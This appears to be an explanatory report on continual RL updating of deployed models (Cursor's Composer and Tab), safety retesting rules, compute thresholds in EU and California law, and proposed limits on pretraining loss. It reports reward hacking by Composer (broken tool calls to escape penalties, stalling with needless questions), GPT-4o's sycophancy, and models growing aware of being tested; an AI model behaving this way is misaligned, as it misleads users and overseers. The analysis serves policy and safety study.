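1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If 80% of the work can be spread across agents (f = 0.8), ten agents make it 3.6 times as fast, a hundred make it 4.8 times as fast, and no number can make it more than five times as fast. Lambert thinks the judgment of a few top researchers and the time experiments take make up much of the work that can't be spread out. Many copies of similar models would also tend to propose similar solutions.

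The last source of friction is that people at the company decide which projects get computing power. Lambert doubts that they will hand billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone. Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but that better models won't remove the problem.

METR's assessment challenges the argument about diminishing returns. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. Amdahl's law is compatible with both views, because its limit depends on f, the share of the work that is sped up. If better models can take over more of the work that now needs a top researcher, f rises and so does the limit. At f = 0.95, the limit is a twentyfold speedup.

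A doubled pace at Anthropic is consistent with Lambert's prediction that 2026 would bring a huge step without a takeoff. A second doubling would be harder to reconcile with linear progress, particularly if it came without a large increase in compute.

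## Updating, retesting and regulating models already in use

A new checkpoint affects users only once its developer deploys it. Most companies do this every few weeks or months, as a named release. The coding company Cursor has cut the interval to a few hours.

### Training on live use

Cursor first used reinforcement learning on users' reactions to update Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Reinforcement learning works best on answers that the current model wrote, so each training step needs fresh reactions to the newest version. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to deploy a checkpoint and collect enough reactions to train the next one. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 25 and dismiss 54 instead of 75.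 Users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the gain came mostly from the model learning when not to suggest an edit.

In March 2026, according to the online course Daily Dose of DS, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent:

1. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the model's work, for instance whether they keep an edit.
2. A data pipeline turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
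3. An RL update changes the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for regressions, which are tasks that the old one did better.
5. If the checkpoint passes, it replaces the one in service.

A full cycle of updating the model can take as little as five hours, which allows about 34 updates a week. Cursor says it trains on real users because they are harder to simulate than the computer on which an agent runs its commands, and a model trained on simulated users also learns the simulation's mistakes.

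The measured gains are modest. According to a daily.dev summary of Cursor's post, users kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The summary also reports a 10.3% shorter delay before a response, which measures speed rather than the quality of the work.

Live training also produced two cases of reward hacking. Composer learned to issue broken tool calls, which let it escape a negative reward, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. It is easy to see how the second habit could arise. Suppose that an edit the user keeps earns 0.75, an edit the user rejects costs 0.25, and making no edit earns 0. If the user would keep the edit with probability p, the expected reward for making it is

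0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model then does best to hold back whenever p is below 25%. This is right for a tool that offers unrequested suggestions, but an agent that holds back when asked to fix a hard bug is avoiding the work.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote on May 2 that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

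A small change in the weight of a reward can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main grader gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main grader 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

Below w = 0.4, training favors the honest answer. Above it, the same procedure favors flattery.

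The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks, with good results on automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI said afterward that it would treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when other results are good.

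### Why most updates come as releases

Frequent updates make this kind of failure harder to catch. Suppose a model solves 80% of a 500-task test and each update lowers its score by a tenth of a percentage point. The standard error of the score is about 1.8 points, so comparing consecutive checkpoints would not reveal the loss. But after a week of updates every five hours, the model would be more than three points worse. To notice a slow decline, a developer has to keep comparing the newest model with a fixed older one. Tests that need people take even longer. If a full safety review takes two weeks, a company that updates as often as Cursor will have made 67 newer checkpoints by the time the results arrive.

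Forgetting is another reason to update models slowly, because each update can damage abilities that the latest data doesn't cover. Goedecke adds that luck strongly affects training, so the same recipe with a different random seed can produce a noticeably better or worse model. A company that makes discrete releases can train several versions and release the best.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued that companies could keep updating a model's weights with RL throughout its deployment. He thinks they mostly don't because it is inconvenient and wouldn't improve performance much without more focused research. The size of Cursor's gains is consistent with that view. Cursor still uses ordinary releases for larger improvements. For Composer 2.5, it returned to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the open checkpoint on which it had built Composer 2, and trained it with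 more compute and harder tasks.

Others, such as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, think learning on the job is the main ability AI models still lack. Patel argued in 2025 that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures. In some long tasks, each step needs only the result of the last, and a model gets better at these simply by making fewer mistakes. Other tasks depend on remembering everything tried so far. An hour-long puzzle with all its files attached may fit in a model's context window, but an engineer who fixes a bug in an hour may draw on years of work with the same software. Tests made up mostly of tasks that don't need long-term memory will make models without it look more useful than they are.

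Cursor's loop doesn't settle this disagreement, because it pools feedback from all its users into a single model. That model may get better at programming in general, but it doesn't learn one company's systems as an employee would. Goedecke writes that many people in 2023 expected fine-tuning a separate copy on each company's code to work, but that the approach has largely fizzled out, for reasons that remain unclear. The examples may be too few to matter, or LoRA may change too little of the model. Gekhman's finding that models are slow to learn new facts from short fine-tuning examples suggests a similar difficulty.

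Separate copies would also be awkward to maintain. A copy's learning is stored in its weights, so a customer who moves to the next base model would probably lose it. If every customer had a different model, a developer could not realistically test them all for safety.

### When to test again

A safety test result applies to one checkpoint, used with particular tools and settings. Later fine-tuning can make the result outdated, and the amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to how outdated it is. A few hundred examples may teach a model little, or they may draw out an ability it nearly had already. Developers can't repeat every test after every gradient update, so they need a rule for when to test again.

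Anthropic's first rule for retesting models, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The tests had to include fine-tuning the model to bring out abilities it did not readily show. The compute threshold applied even in the middle of a training run, but a model with three times the compute of the last one tested could go unexamined until the next quarterly check.

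The time limit existed mainly because of fine-tuning. Turning V3 into R1 added only about 5.5% to the GPU-hours DeepSeek had already used, far short of a fourfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, and kept the fourfold trigger for risk-relevant domains. The version adopted in February 2026 relies less on such multiples. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the analysis.

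OpenAI has also moved from counting compute to judging each case. Its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards. It specifically includes incremental updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. A company can find an unexpected gain only by looking for it, so the rule depends on quick automated tests of every update, with slower expert testing when the scores are high enough.

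Judgment is a better basis than a compute multiple for deciding when to retest a fine-tuned model, because a small run can matter a great deal. But it leaves the decision with a company that may want to ship the update. Any rule about when to retest also has limits, as the GPT-4o case shows. OpenAI tested that update before release, but not for the behavior that went wrong.

### Rules that count training compute

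Governments have mostly used compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that compute appealed to regulators because large pretraining runs need scarce chips and a great deal of power, so few companies can do them, and regulators can find those companies. Scaling laws also allow a rough forecast of a model's abilities from its training compute. Both advantages weaken if companies can make models much more capable by other means. Caputo doubts that the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" can cover the new reasoning models without stretching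 it quite far.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, as well as pretraining, toward a model's cumulative compute. If a developer keeps training its own model, even after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so repeated updates can push the total over 10^25 floating-point operations.

When another company modifies the model, the guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that counts as a provider under this rule has duties only for its modification.

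Suppose that an outside company had made R1 from DeepSeek-V3. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^24. Even if R1's share of the FLOP was as large as its share of the GPU-hours, the work on it would have used about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the threshold. The company would therefore not have become a provider under this criterion, even though R1 is one of the best-documented capability gains from fine-tuning. Composer 1.5 would exceed the threshold, because Cursor used more compute after pretraining than the base model had needed.

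A one-third threshold is sensible if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork when they adapt a model to their own business, but it doesn't work as a test of whether the modified model can do something new. The Commission calls the criterion indicative, which leaves the Commission room to change the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". If a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^25 of RL, the total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A second RL run of the same size brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated model becomes a frontier model even though no single run reached the threshold. The total excludes the developer's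 other experiments because it counts only the training that produced the model.

Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law is precise about how fine-tuning counts when determining whether a model is covered, but it largely lets the company decide when an update needs a new report.

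The threshold now looks too high, because McCandlish disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models fell below it. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

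Lowering the compute threshold by a factor of ten would cover more models, but DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would still fall below it, and the same problem will return if algorithms keep improving. McCandlish therefore wants rules to consider compute, what models can do, and how fast AI is speeding up research.

The disclosure also matters for proposed international agreements. backslashN points to one, Plan A, which assumed that countries could safely publish better algorithms because every computing cluster large enough to exploit them would be supervised. If frontier models need much less compute than outsiders believed, smaller, unsupervised clusters may become dangerous sooner.

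Caputo's forecast has partly failed, since it relied on reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, and OpenAI's pretraining has sped up sharply since early 2026. The case against relying on compute thresholds still holds, because better algorithms can raise capability at a given level of compute in pretraining as well as in RL.

### A limit on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls when a developer finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more chips, so a threshold based on loss captures algorithmic progress that a compute threshold misses. In a post on November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to slow development. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought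 monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. Current auditing methods should also work less well by then, as models become more aware of being tested. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. The post did not propose this range as the limit.

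Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called the proposal a valuable contribution and agreed that developers need shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

One problem with limiting models by their loss is that loss doesn't capture the effects of RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan sees loss as setting a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

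Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can game the number. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that changes to the training method could raise a model's loss without weakening it, at almost no cost. As a crude example, a developer could train a model to reserve 5% of every prediction for a token that never appears in ordinary text. The probability of each right token would fall by a twentieth, and the loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or 0.051. In use, the software would block the extra token and recover the original predictions. At OpenAI's recent pace, a loss difference of 0.051 equals about four months of progress.

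An auditor would spot that trick quickly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether its loss drops suspiciously fast. They worry more about ambiguous cases. A company may have good reasons to train a model to predict several future tokens at once or to change its tokenizer, and nobody has defined which of these changes would count as gaming the limit.

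Differences between companies' tokenizers are a smaller problem, because developers could compare models fairly by measuring loss per character on one shared set of texts. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers loss per token and would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character removes this effect. If one model splits a 1,000-character passage into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 300 with an average loss of 0.6, both have a total loss of 180, or 0.18 per character. Several OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment was easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

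Kaplan's third objection is the most serious, because it suggests that a limit could do harm. If companies can't lower their loss, they may put more effort into RL, perhaps on smaller base models. Kaplan thinks RL carries a greater risk of misalignment, or behavior that people didn't intend. Anthropic trains on thousands of RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks. 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because of a faulty reward, which is a mild example of the same problem.

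A limit would also let companies keep looking for better training methods while it was in force. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that someone could leak or steal, or that a company could apply all at once when the limit ended. They would like to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because that also slows the search for better methods.

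Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal. They think its incomplete coverage is a reason to add further limits, not to reject it, unless it crowds out something better. In their view, the delay would be useful even if faster progress followed, as long as the extra time did more good than the catch-up did harm. They also want an independent third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post did not specify. But they find it plausible that post-training alone could turn a current base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. They therefore expect a lasting slowdown to need other limits too.

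How much a cap would slow progress depends on how much fine-tuning can do without better pretraining. From the 52% figure for open-weight models, Ivanov infers that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Closed models may behave differently, and companies would have a strong reason to get more out of RL if it were the main way left to improve models. But RL might also slow down. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with a lower pretraining loss improved faster during RL, so a cap would probably hold back some of the gains from RL, even though it doesn't directly measure them.

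Loss has a practical advantage over capability tests for regulating models that change often. A developer can measure it before RL begins, and that measurement applies to every version later fine-tuned from the same base model. Tests of finished capabilities come later and must be repeated after each update. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra calls perplexity, which is calculated from loss, a natural metric to track and limit under many schemes for pacing development. Mowshowitz also considers it useful but says it leaves out at least half of what matters.

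Kaplan would keep tracking loss but add three measures: an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Kaplan would combine this with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research. Pachocki's limits were also meant to use "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than the headlines suggested. Neither company has yet named a number at which it would stop.
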